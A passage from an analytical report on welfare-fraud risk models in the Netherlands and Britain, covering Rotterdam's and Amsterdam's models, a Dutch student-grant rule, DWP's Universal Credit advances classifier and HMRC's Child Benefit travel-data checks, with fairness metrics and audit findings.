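| Is single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

Trouble paying her bills is what finally puts this woman over the line, and it is also a common reason for needing welfare.

The tests show whom the model flagged but not whom it flagged wrongly, because Rotterdam would not say which groups its investigators had found at fault. Some of the high-scoring groups may have broken the rules more often. The journalists also had to use the training data, which does not represent the city's welfare recipients, although tests with artificial data mostly gave similar results.

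### Earlier warnings in Rotterdam

The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had criticized the model in April 2021, almost two years before the journalists published these tests. Its report *gekleurde technologie* reported that nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms and that the city did not check whether they worked better than older methods. People called in for a review could not see what part the algorithm had played. The audit office also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy for a trait such as ethnic origin and bias the results.

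Days later, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the city council to stop the profiling until it was clear whether it could be lawful. The city accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations but did not stop the profiling immediately. In 2021 it removed the inputs for sex and several for language, according to a list in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). It kept age, number of children and a mother's age when she first gave birth.

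Rotterdam had stopped using the model by early 2022, before the 2023 investigation that some accounts suggest ended it. The city then tried to design a replacement but gave up because it could not rule out bias, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, a government website where Dutch agencies describe their algorithms. The auditors were much less critical when they later reviewed the city's algorithms again, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI*.

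### Smart Check in Amsterdam

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening new welfare applications, not people already receiving benefits. Caseworkers read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong in more than half of them. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

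Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that keeps the effect of each input separate. In its simplest form, it adds them up:

log-odds(worth investigating) = constant + effect of input 1 + effect of input 2 + … + effect of input 15

An official can therefore see how much a factor such as an applicant's assets added to the score. That is very difficult with Rotterdam's 500 trees, in which the effect of one answer depends on the others. Smart Check's 15 inputs included previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. Amsterdam left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes.

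An application was flagged if it scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one official would then check whether the application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide whether to grant benefits. The city also planned training and written instructions to protect against automation bias.

The training labels came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data can easily flag too many ordinary applicants.

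In autumn 2021, the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. Members were worried about bias and the use of personal data. The city responded by reducing the number of inputs and dropping age, but in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and should end. It also called the algorithm disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with the support of its data protection officer, its personal data commission and Deloitte.

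### Four measures of fairness

Amsterdam first tested Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

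Whether a model is fair depends partly on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants (statistical parity) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
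| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure and foreign applicants worse by the other three. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

The measures conflict because the groups have different base rates. The figures above imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data, and 60% of the others, were worth investigating. Two of the measures are related as follows:

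false positive rate = false positive share ÷ (1 − base rate)

If the city had met its goal exactly, it would have wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group. Among applicants who did not need investigating, it would still have flagged 28% of the Dutch and 37% of the non-Dutch.

An invented example with smaller numbers shows the same conflict. Group A and group B each have 100 applicants. In group A, 50 need investigating, and in group B, 20 do. The model finds 80% of them in both groups. Group A's results stay the same, while the city tries three ways of making group B's results match:

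| | Group A | B, equal false positive rate | B, equal false positive share | B, equal false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 40 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Share of applicants flagged | 50% | 32% | 26% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 50% | 38% | 20% |
| False positive share | 10% | 16% | 10% | 4% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 12.5% | 5% |

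Each attempt equalizes one measure and leaves the other three unequal. Even a perfect model would flag 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, which violates statistical parity.

A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But as long as base rates differ, a model that wrongly flags anyone can't satisfy all four measures. The base rates are doubtful, since they come from officials' judgments about whom to investigate and what counted as a problem.

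### Reweighting and the live pilot

Amsterdam tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, which makes some past cases count more than others. In an invented example, 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases carry the label "investigation worthy". The software could count each non-Western case with the label as 50/60 (0.83) of a case and each one without it as 50/40 (1.25), which makes the weighted share 50%. Swapping the two weights for the Western group brings its share to 50% as well. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the software is less likely to rely on inputs that act as proxies for it.

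Amsterdam's weights worked in this direction. When the city tested the new model on the old applications, the gap in false positive share almost disappeared, but the gap in false discovery rate grew. So did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. The same 15 inputs produce everyone's score, so if an input common among foreign applicants counts for less, others must count for more, and some of those may be common among parents.

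In mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The direction of the bias changed again:

| Who did the screening | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, old applications | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

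In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were correct about as often as theirs, although internal tests had indicated a 20% improvement in accuracy. Because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

The model probably flagged too many applicants because its threshold was too low, and Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The weights suited the old cases and would overcorrect if nationality was less closely linked to problems among the new applicants. City staff also decided which flags were wrong, so a change in their judgments would look like a change in the model.

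Chance may have contributed too. In an invented example, if the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the gap would be 22%. With these counts, a difference at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike.

The project team wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

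### Should Amsterdam have built it?

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks the model was a bad idea from the start. He objects to using data about past behavior to judge what people will do. He also warned before the pilot that correcting for migration background could leave a bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women or migrant women in certain postal codes, and that nobody might notice. The unexpected gap for parents supports his warning. Biases against such groups are also hard to detect, because dividing 1,600 applications by nationality, sex and parenthood gives eight groups of 200 on average, and some would contain too few wrong flags to measure a gap reliably.

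Others think the test worked. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias as well as the model's, which agencies rarely do, and dropped the model when it failed. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the city then went back to caseworkers whose selections it had also found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials. Amsterdam has promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

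The pilot is good evidence that a bias test on old applications can't replace a live trial. It is weaker evidence that such a model can never work, since the city tried one type of model and stopped before adjusting the threshold. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser for the city, has nevertheless ruled out using AI to assess welfare applicants again.

The Participation Council's objection doesn't depend on how the bias tests turned out. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, about 48 of the 1,600 in the pilot were, and the city scored all 1,600 to look for them. The city could reply that Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are more common and can leave people in debt. But the council represented the people whom wrong flags would harm, and the city overruled it.

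Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the existing system discriminated too. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on problems such as the rising cost of living and the burden of reporting every change in circumstances. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who have not applied. A right to appeal might not have changed many minds. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal increased benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

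### A student-grant rule with three inputs

Simple rules can discriminate too. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a hand-written rule to look for students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. The rule gave higher scores to students who were young, in vocational education or living near their parents. Scores ran from 0 to 180, and 60 or more counted as high risk. Staff used the risk categories to decide whom to investigate. More than 350,000 students received a score.

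In 2023, a group of lawyers reported that 97% of their 397 clients accused of this kind of fraud had a migration background, according to van Schie and colleagues. People who hire a lawyer may not be typical, but a larger audit by the Dutch nonprofit Algorithm Audit combined DUO's records with national statistics on students' origins and found that the rule disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background.

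Auditors often can't get data on ethnic origin because of privacy law. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, therefore tested whether they could have found the problem without it. They took 214,599 students from 2014, and software sorted them into clusters using only the rule's three inputs and its high-risk flags. The researchers then estimated how many students in each cluster had a non-European migration background:

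| Cluster | Students | High risk | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often in vocational education and living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The software was looking for clusters that differed in risk, so those differences were expected. The more useful result is that the clusters also differed in migration background, which the software had no data on. An auditor without data on origin could therefore have used the clusters to decide which students to look at more closely. However, DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 students, so the researchers measured who got a high score but could not tell how many of those scores were wrong.

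The education minister apologized in 2024 for indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage, and the government set aside €61 million for compensation. The rule was far easier to understand than Rotterdam's model, but it had run for more than ten years before anyone noticed the problem.

More than a hundred Dutch municipalities spent two decades rating benefit recipients with a spreadsheet and a short program called the *fraudescorekaart*, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*. It took account of education, neighborhood, parenthood and gender, and a high score could lead to an unannounced home visit. Amsterdam was one of the municipalities that used it.

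### What the public register leaves out

The Algorithm Register should make it easier for people to find out about such systems, but agencies write their own entries, and some are wrong or out of date. According to Rotterdam's entry, its model did not use age or health, but age was its most important input. The inputs listed in van Schie and colleagues also include medical exemptions and psychological problems, which the city removed only in 2021.

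Amsterdam registered Smart Check before the pilot. The entry was last changed in September 2025, nearly two years after the city abandoned the model, but it still describes Smart Check as fairer and more accurate than staff. It lists the model as "out of use" without giving a reason or any results from the pilot. The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam describes the results as positive, which is hard to reconcile with the figures the city gave journalists.

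An independent check of the register's entries would help, as would a requirement to publish test results after a trial. Auditors in Utrecht have also asked their city for a better register. Their report, *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (Gemeente Utrecht, 2025), finds that officials mostly failed to follow up on the risks of the city's algorithms and recommends making the city's ethics assessments less optional.

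## The Universal Credit advances model in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model since 2021 to check requests for Universal Credit advances. An advance is a loan to a new claimant who needs money before the first Universal Credit payment, which usually comes about five weeks after the claim. Claimants can borrow up to the estimated amount of that first payment. In the financial year ending 2025, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

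DWP once interviewed every applicant before paying an advance. It then opened online applications, and fraudsters took advantage. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, cites a National Audit Office estimate of 100,000 fraudulent requests in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. DWP responded with several new checks, including the model. In July 2025 it was still the only machine-learning model DWP used at scale, according to the department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025).

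### From a request to a decision

The model is a classifier, meaning it sorts requests into high risk and not high risk. DWP trained it on the outcomes of past requests. When someone asks for an advance, the Universal Credit system sends data from the claim to the model, which estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the probability is high enough, an official reviews the available evidence before any money is paid and approves or declines the request.

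DWP says that the model makes no automated decisions. This is true of refusals, but DWP automatically approves requests, usually on the same day, if neither the model nor another fraud check flags them. Automating approvals is sensible because a wrong approval costs DWP money, while a wrong refusal can leave someone without food. Someone who is refused can make another request, and the refusal does not automatically end their Universal Credit claim.

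### Blind referral and control cases

DWP does not tell the official the risk score, or even that a model made the referral. It also sends officials some randomly chosen requests that the model rated as low risk, as controls. Each measure protects against a different form of automation bias.

Hiding the model's risk score stops officials from using it as evidence. An official who sees a 90% risk of fraud may look for a reason to refuse and stop at the first one. Hiding the source of a referral also stops officials from assuming that the model detected something they can't see. The source can plausibly be hidden because DWP's other fraud checks also produce referrals.

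If officials saw only flagged requests, they could come to treat a request's arrival as a sign of fraud, even if they knew nothing about the model. Mixing in control cases, which the model did not flag, helps to prevent this. How well it works depends on the proportion of control cases, which DWP does not give. If the model flagged 10,000 requests and DWP added 1,000 control cases, an official who assumed that every case was flagged would be right ten times out of eleven. Adding 10,000 control cases would protect better, but another 9,000 people, most of them honest, would have to wait for an official.

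Blind referral also makes the model easier to evaluate. Since officials can't tell flagged requests from control cases, a higher refusal rate among the flagged ones should reflect the requests and not the officials' trust in the model. Blinding also keeps the model's flags from influencing the labels that will train the next version.

Blinding has a drawback, as with the Dutch childcare model, because officials can't object to a bad reason for a flag if they never see it. It also doesn't help if officials and the model are biased in the same way, because their agreement will then look like accuracy. DWP could measure the effect of blinding by showing the score to some officials and comparing their refusals with those of colleagues who don't see it.

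### Who gets referred

For the fairness assessment, DWP analyzed requests from April 2024 to March 2025, counting each claimant once. It compared how often the model referred people in each group with how often it referred people in a reference group, which for age was people aged 35 to 44. It then compared how often those referrals were "correct", meaning that an official declined the request. A ratio of 1 means no difference from the reference group.

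| Group | Referred | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals (compared with UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples (compared with single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness (compared with others) | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as the reference group, but officials were a little over half as likely to decline their requests. The oldest group had a ratio of 49 but made up only 0.1% of the data. Most people over 65 can't claim Universal Credit, and those who can are on it through a younger partner or a transfer from an older benefit.

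DWP warns against concluding that some groups commit more fraud, because fraudsters lie about their circumstances. A 25-year-old using an invented identity might claim to be 60, and the model could then learn to flag claims from 60-year-olds. This explanation is reasonable, but honest 60-year-olds can still be paid late as a result.

British equality law protects nine characteristics, but DWP could test the model for bias on only one of them, age. It collects data on the others through optional questions and uses the answers only if at least 70% of a group responds. Too few of the people the model flagged had answered, so DWP could not test for bias by sex, ethnic origin or disability, or against combinations such as older women. It offers the illness and nationality figures as extra information and says that nationality is not a protected characteristic. That is a strange reading of the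 Equality Act 2010, which defines race as including nationality.

The National Audit Office had reported two years earlier that DWP had only a limited ability to test for unfair effects, partly because claimants left these questions blank. Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Trendall. That may be too pessimistic, because DWP could look for clusters of similar applicants with high scores, as Holstege and colleagues did for the Dutch student-grant rule, and then survey people in the clusters the model flags most.

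### DWP's test of a "good" outcome

DWP calls an outcome "good" if the two ratios point in the same direction, so officials should decline a larger share of referrals from groups the model refers more often and a smaller share from groups it refers less often. Couples, people with an illness and the two youngest age groups pass this test. The three oldest age groups and non-UK nationals fail it. DWP accepted that for some age groups the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it, but still concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination.

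According to DWP, ratios that agree suggest that the model refers each group at a rate consistent with how common fraud is among its requests. This does not follow. For any group,

referral rate × precision = fraud rate × sensitivity

because both sides give the share of all requests that are fraudulent and flagged. Suppose fraud is twice as common in group B as in group A, and the model finds half the fraud in each. If its precision is also the same in both groups, it will refer people in group B exactly twice as often. The referrals match the fraud perfectly, yet DWP's test would call this result inconsistent.

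The figures for non-UK nationals look much like this example. They could mean that fraud is more common among requests made in the name of non-UK nationals, or that it is equally common among UK nationals but the model misses more of it. The ratios can't show which explanation is right. The control cases could help, if there are enough of them, because they show how often officials decline requests that the model let through in each group.

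DWP's test also leaves out how many honest people the model refers. The number depends on the precision in the reference group:

wrong-referral ratio = referral ratio × (1 − precision × correct-referral ratio) ÷ (1 − precision)

The fairness assessment gives no precision, only ratios. If precision were 30% among people aged 35 to 44, it would be 0.58 × 30%, or 17.4%, among those aged 55 to 65. The model would then wrongly refer the older group 2.80 × 0.826 ÷ 0.7, or about 3.3, times as often. Other assumptions give these ratios:

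| Group | Precision 10% | Precision 30% | Precision 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Couples | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| People reporting an illness | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The model wrongly refers people aged 55 to 65 at least 2.8 times as often as the reference group, whatever its precision. People under 25 pass DWP's test even though the model also wrongly refers them more often. Couples also pass, because both their ratios are below 1, but the model wrongly refers them more often than single people if its precision is above about 21%.

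These ratios use the measure Amsterdam chose, wrong flags as a share of all applicants. Fairness measures conflict, so DWP can't be blamed for failing some of them. But it should pick one that counts the honest people affected, because the assessment is meant to protect them.

### How much better than chance

DWP says that the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random control sample at identifying fraudulent requests. The sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", which sounds like equal numbers of each. That can't be right. If officials decline a share H of the high-risk requests and a share L of the low-risk ones, a sample with equal numbers would give:

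ratio = H ÷ ((H + L) ÷ 2)

Even if officials declined none of the low-risk requests (L = 0), the ratio would be only 2. DWP must mean that it samples both kinds at the same rate, such as 1% of each. The sample then resembles the requests as a whole, so 2.9 is a fair comparison with choosing at random. Rotterdam's model was 1.5 times as good as random selection, according to the city's own evaluation.

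The model finds 2.9 times as many fraudulent requests as a random selection of the same size would, but it can still miss most fraud. If it flags 1% of requests, for example, it finds 2.9% of the fraudulent ones. DWP's other checks may find some of the rest.

Its precision is probably low too. DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances cost between nothing and £60 million in the year to March 2025, or at most 7.5% of the money it paid. If 7.5% of requests are fraudulent, precision is 2.9 × 7.5%, or about 22%. This figure is rough because DWP's estimate covers money rather than requests and leaves out fraud that DWP stopped. But it suggests that more than three-quarters of the people the model refers may have made legitimate requests.

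All of these figures count a refusal as proof of fraud, so the model's measured success rises when an official refuses an honest person's request. A second official could recheck a sample of refusals to find out how often this happens.

### What the model saves

Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior civil servant, gave the first figures for savings in a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending. He wrote that the model directly saved less than £5.0 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that officials then declined (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). That is about 2,300 refusals a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid. The model saved at most £1.7 million a year, about 0.2% of the money DWP pays in advances.

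It is unclear whether the savings cover the model's cost. Trendall reports that DWP did not answer when journalists asked. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said the savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate.

DWP replies that the direct savings leave out most of the benefit. It credits the model with helping to more than halve advances fraud, and its estimates did fall:

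| Period | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|
| About 18 months before the 2020 audit | £98–147 million |
| Financial year ending 2022 | £20–85 million |
| Financial year ending 2025 | £0–60 million |

The later estimates use a wider definition of fraud than the auditors did, so the fall since 2020 is probably real. The last two ranges overlap too much to establish a further fall. The model's direct savings are far too small to explain a drop of tens of millions of pounds. The model may also deter people from attempting fraud, which would not appear in the count of refusals, but DWP's other checks may deter them too. Schofield attributes the larger reduction to the department's "overall control improvements".

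He also told the committee that DWP can't measure advances fraud precisely, because it has no formal program of random checks. But the department already sends officials a random sample of requests to calculate the 2.9 figure. The sample may be too small for a good national estimate, but DWP could publish its size and the share of requests that officials declined, so that anyone could work out the model's precision.

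The harm also looks fairly small, and it is far milder than in MiDAS or Robodebt. Of the applicants whom the model refers and an official then approves, half get their money within a day of asking. Most other applicants get it the same day, but people subject to DWP's other fraud checks wait just as long. At a precision of 22%, the 7,000 refusals would mean that about 25,000 other people had to wait over the three years. Even a day's wait matters to someone with no money, and the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took.

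Claimants whom officials wrongly refuse an advance are the worst affected, but DWP's measure of delay excludes them. The model does modest good with modest harm to claimants if such refusals are rare, but the case for it is much weaker if they are common, because some of the savings would then be money withheld from people entitled to borrow it.

### How the details came out

DWP published very little about the model for its first four years. In December 2024, the Guardian reported on an internal fairness analysis that DWP had released to the Public Law Project under freedom of information law. The analysis found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Campaigners kept asking for a full assessment, which DWP published in July 2025.

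The department was also slow to describe the model under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the British counterpart of the Dutch register. The government introduced the standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for departments in 2024, through guidance rather than legislation. Public bodies fill in a set form for each algorithmic tool, covering its purpose, data, human review and risks. Few did so at first, and according to Trendall, all but nine of the 125 records online in April 2026 dated from 2025 or later.

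DWP published its record under the standard, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in December 2025. The record describes the classifier and repeats much of the fairness assessment, but DWP withheld 17 fields, including those on how often it uses the model, what type of classifier it is, how much data went into it and how complete the data were.

DWP withheld this information under a freedom of information exemption for material that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. It has a fair argument for hiding the exact inputs and their weights, because a fraudster could use them to avoid a flag. The number of requests the model refers in a year and the kind of classifier seem much harder to exploit. Amsterdam published even its model's inputs and threshold.

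Someone who disagrees with a refusal under freedom of information law can complain and, if the complaint succeeds, have the ruling enforced. The transparency standard uses the same exemptions but has no such complaints process. Selman told Trendall that departments therefore risk "marking their own homework". A simple improvement would be to let the body that hears freedom of information complaints also review what departments leave out of their transparency records.

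Members of Parliament have had mixed success in getting more information. DWP sent the Public Accounts Committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness on 10 July 2026, and the committee published it in September (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). In October, Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic.

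In *Social Security Benefits* (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026), Lilian Greenwood, answering for DWP, replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". She gave none of the figures, then listed other measures against fraud.

The answer may be literally correct, because the advances model flags loan requests, not benefit claims, and sends them to an official who decides on payment, not to a fraud investigator. But an MP unaware of the model would have learned nothing about it from this reply. By then DWP had published referral ratios by age and told the committee about the 7,000 refusals, so it could have given at least part of what Spencer asked for.

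### Challenging a refusal

DWP says that a refused advance can be appealed, as all payment decisions "can be appealed as standard", and that there is no separate process for the model. It does not specify whether this means an appeal to an independent tribunal or only a second look by the department, and it cites no rule that gives a right to a tribunal in these cases. Most people would probably find it more useful to make a new request, since a tribunal would be unlikely to decide before the first benefit payment arrived.

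Blind referral makes it harder to challenge the flag itself, because the official who declines a request does not know that a model selected it and so can't tell the applicant. DWP's general privacy policy mentions that it may use artificial intelligence to process data, but it does not tell applicants that a model flagged their own request. Selman argues that people can't use their rights unless they know when an automated tool played a part in a decision about them. DWP could tell applicants and still keep the referral blind by having the computer system add a notice to the decision letter after the official has decided.

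### A model for reviewing existing claims

DWP is now testing another model that would help choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. The department says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026). Researchers have warned that some claimants could be put at a disadvantage.

These Targeted Case Reviews check whether a person is getting the right amount. According to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, DWP may find that it is paying someone too much or too little, or that there may be fraud. A research group at York Law School has spent two years studying how claimants experience the process, and its September 2026 report, *Millions Reviewed*, is about making the reviews fairer.

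A model should achieve higher precision on Universal Credit claims than on advances, because overpayments are common among claims. But a wrong flag could do more harm, because it would affect a person's regular income instead of a one-off loan, and someone who is ill or disorganized may fail to produce evidence in time. Such failures could also distort the labels if DWP trained the model on past reviews.

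Blind referral would probably also help less. Reviewers know that most claims they see were selected because they may be wrong, so hiding the score only partly removes the suggestion of error. Control cases would matter more, and DWP already has a good source of them in the random sample behind its fraud and error statistics. It could score those claims with the new model, hide the scores from the reviewers, and compare them with the reviewers' findings. That would measure the model's precision and sensitivity before DWP used it to select claims for review.

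## Child Benefit and travel records in Britain: a safeguard removed

In autumn 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspended Child Benefit payments to 23,794 families because travel records suggested they had moved abroad. Most were still entitled to the money. HMRC's smaller trial the year before had included a payroll check that removed some wrong flags, but HMRC had then dropped it. The fullest account is the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

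Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families. In 2026 it pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child, and parents generally have to live in the UK to get it. HMRC may hear nothing from a family between the first claim and the child's 16th birthday, so if they emigrate without reporting it, the payments can continue for years. HMRC estimates that it overpaid £270 million in the financial year ending 2025, or 2% of its Child Benefit spending. Unreported moves abroad are among the most common causes.

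### How the matching worked

The exercise used data matching, not machine learning. HMRC sent claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office compared them with passenger details that airlines submit before a flight, and told HMRC which claimants appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

Britain does not collect border control data on people leaving, and the systems that the Home Office uses for data sharing don't hold its data on arrivals. A family who flew out and had no recorded flight home could therefore look like emigrants. This could happen for several reasons:

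- Airlines submit details of passengers who then don't fly. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman who stayed behind because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate.
- The data covered only flights, so they missed anyone who came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel.
- People in Northern Ireland could fly back to Ireland and cross the land border, which left no record of their return to the UK.
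- In some cases the Home Office just had no record of a return, which neither department has fully explained, according to The Detail.

The Home Office had advised HMRC that the travel data could not establish where someone lived and were only a starting point for further enquiries.

### The pilot and the first rollout

In the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 matches. Experienced staff then checked the payroll system, through which employers report wages and tax, for signs that each claimant was still working in the UK. This removed 12% of the matches. HMRC opened enquiries into 3,656 of the remaining claimants and found 61% of them ineligible. It projected savings of £366 million over five years, with a return of about £14 for every £1 spent.

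The random sample gave HMRC a fair idea of how many matches to expect nationally. But HMRC did not investigate the claimants who had no match, so the sample was not a control and the pilot could not show how many emigrants were missing from the travel data.

HMRC changed several steps before the first rollout, which began in August 2025:

| Step | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Period searched for absences | 12 months | 5 years |
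| Payroll check | Before opening an enquiry | Moved to the end of the enquiry |
| Payment | Suspended immediately | Suspended immediately |
| Questions on the form | 14 | 73 for trips to most of Europe, 18 for other trips |

HMRC moved the payroll check because it was short of experienced staff. It had planned to use people who had checked tax credits, another benefit, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading payroll records takes judgement, since a payment might be a pension or come from an international employer, and HMRC decided that the check was too complicated for beginners. It could have opened fewer enquiries until the experienced staff arrived. Instead, families lost their payments before anyone looked for evidence that they were still in the country.

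Ministers gave Parliament two different explanations for the missing check. They first said that HMRC had "inadvertently omitted" it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, a record of written answers. Parallel Parliament also records that on 19 November they said HMRC had excluded it "in order to streamline the process". The auditors' account supports the second explanation, since staff had made the decision at a workshop in May.

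HMRC says it did not automate these decisions, because an official suspended each payment. But without the payroll check, the official had little evidence other than the match.

The longer search period was an accident. HMRC did not notice it until after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants with a match had stayed about the same. The longer period increased the risk of investigating parents over an absence from before their child was born. Old trips are also harder to explain. In some letters, HMRC asked about holidays three years earlier, and it wanted return tickets, bank statements, a school letter and a summary from the family's doctor. As in Robodebt, people had to disprove a government record with documents they might no longer have.

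HMRC lengthened the form because some people who move to Europe can still claim under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the European Union. It sent the 14-page version to everyone whose recorded trip was to the European Economic Area, whatever their nationality, and believes these people were most of the claimants. It had not tested the form or consulted its own customer service specialists.

### Expansion before the results were in

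HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August and began expanding in mid-September. Parents had a month to reply, so HMRC had little time to learn from the first cases. It tracked how many claims were ineligible and how much money it saved, but did not directly measure how claimants were treated.

Around mid-October, HMRC realized something was wrong, mainly because more parents were phoning. It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, the most in any week, before stopping at the end of the month. Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, called the rollout "cavalier" (Dunton, 2025, *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*).

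### Why the published rates differ

The National Audit Office compared the results of the pilot and the first rollout as they stood in April 2026:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Confirmed eligible | 34% | 37% |
| Removed by the payroll check | 13% | 22% |
| Undecided | 0% | 3% |

The 54% and HMRC's 61% describe the same 2,245 ineligible claimants in the pilot. HMRC divided them by the 3,656 enquiries it had opened. The auditors also counted the 527 people whom the payroll check had already removed, because the rollout's total includes people like them. Calculated HMRC's way, the rollout's rate would be:

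9,010 ÷ (23,794 − 5,327) = 49%

Precision therefore fell from 54% to 38% by the auditors' measure, or from 61% to 49% by HMRC's.

Other published rates for the rollout differ mainly because of their dates:

| Share ineligible | Date of the count | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | End of December 2025 | 1,019 of all 23,794, with thousands still open |
| 8% | End of December 2025, revised later | About 1,000 of 13,800 closed cases |
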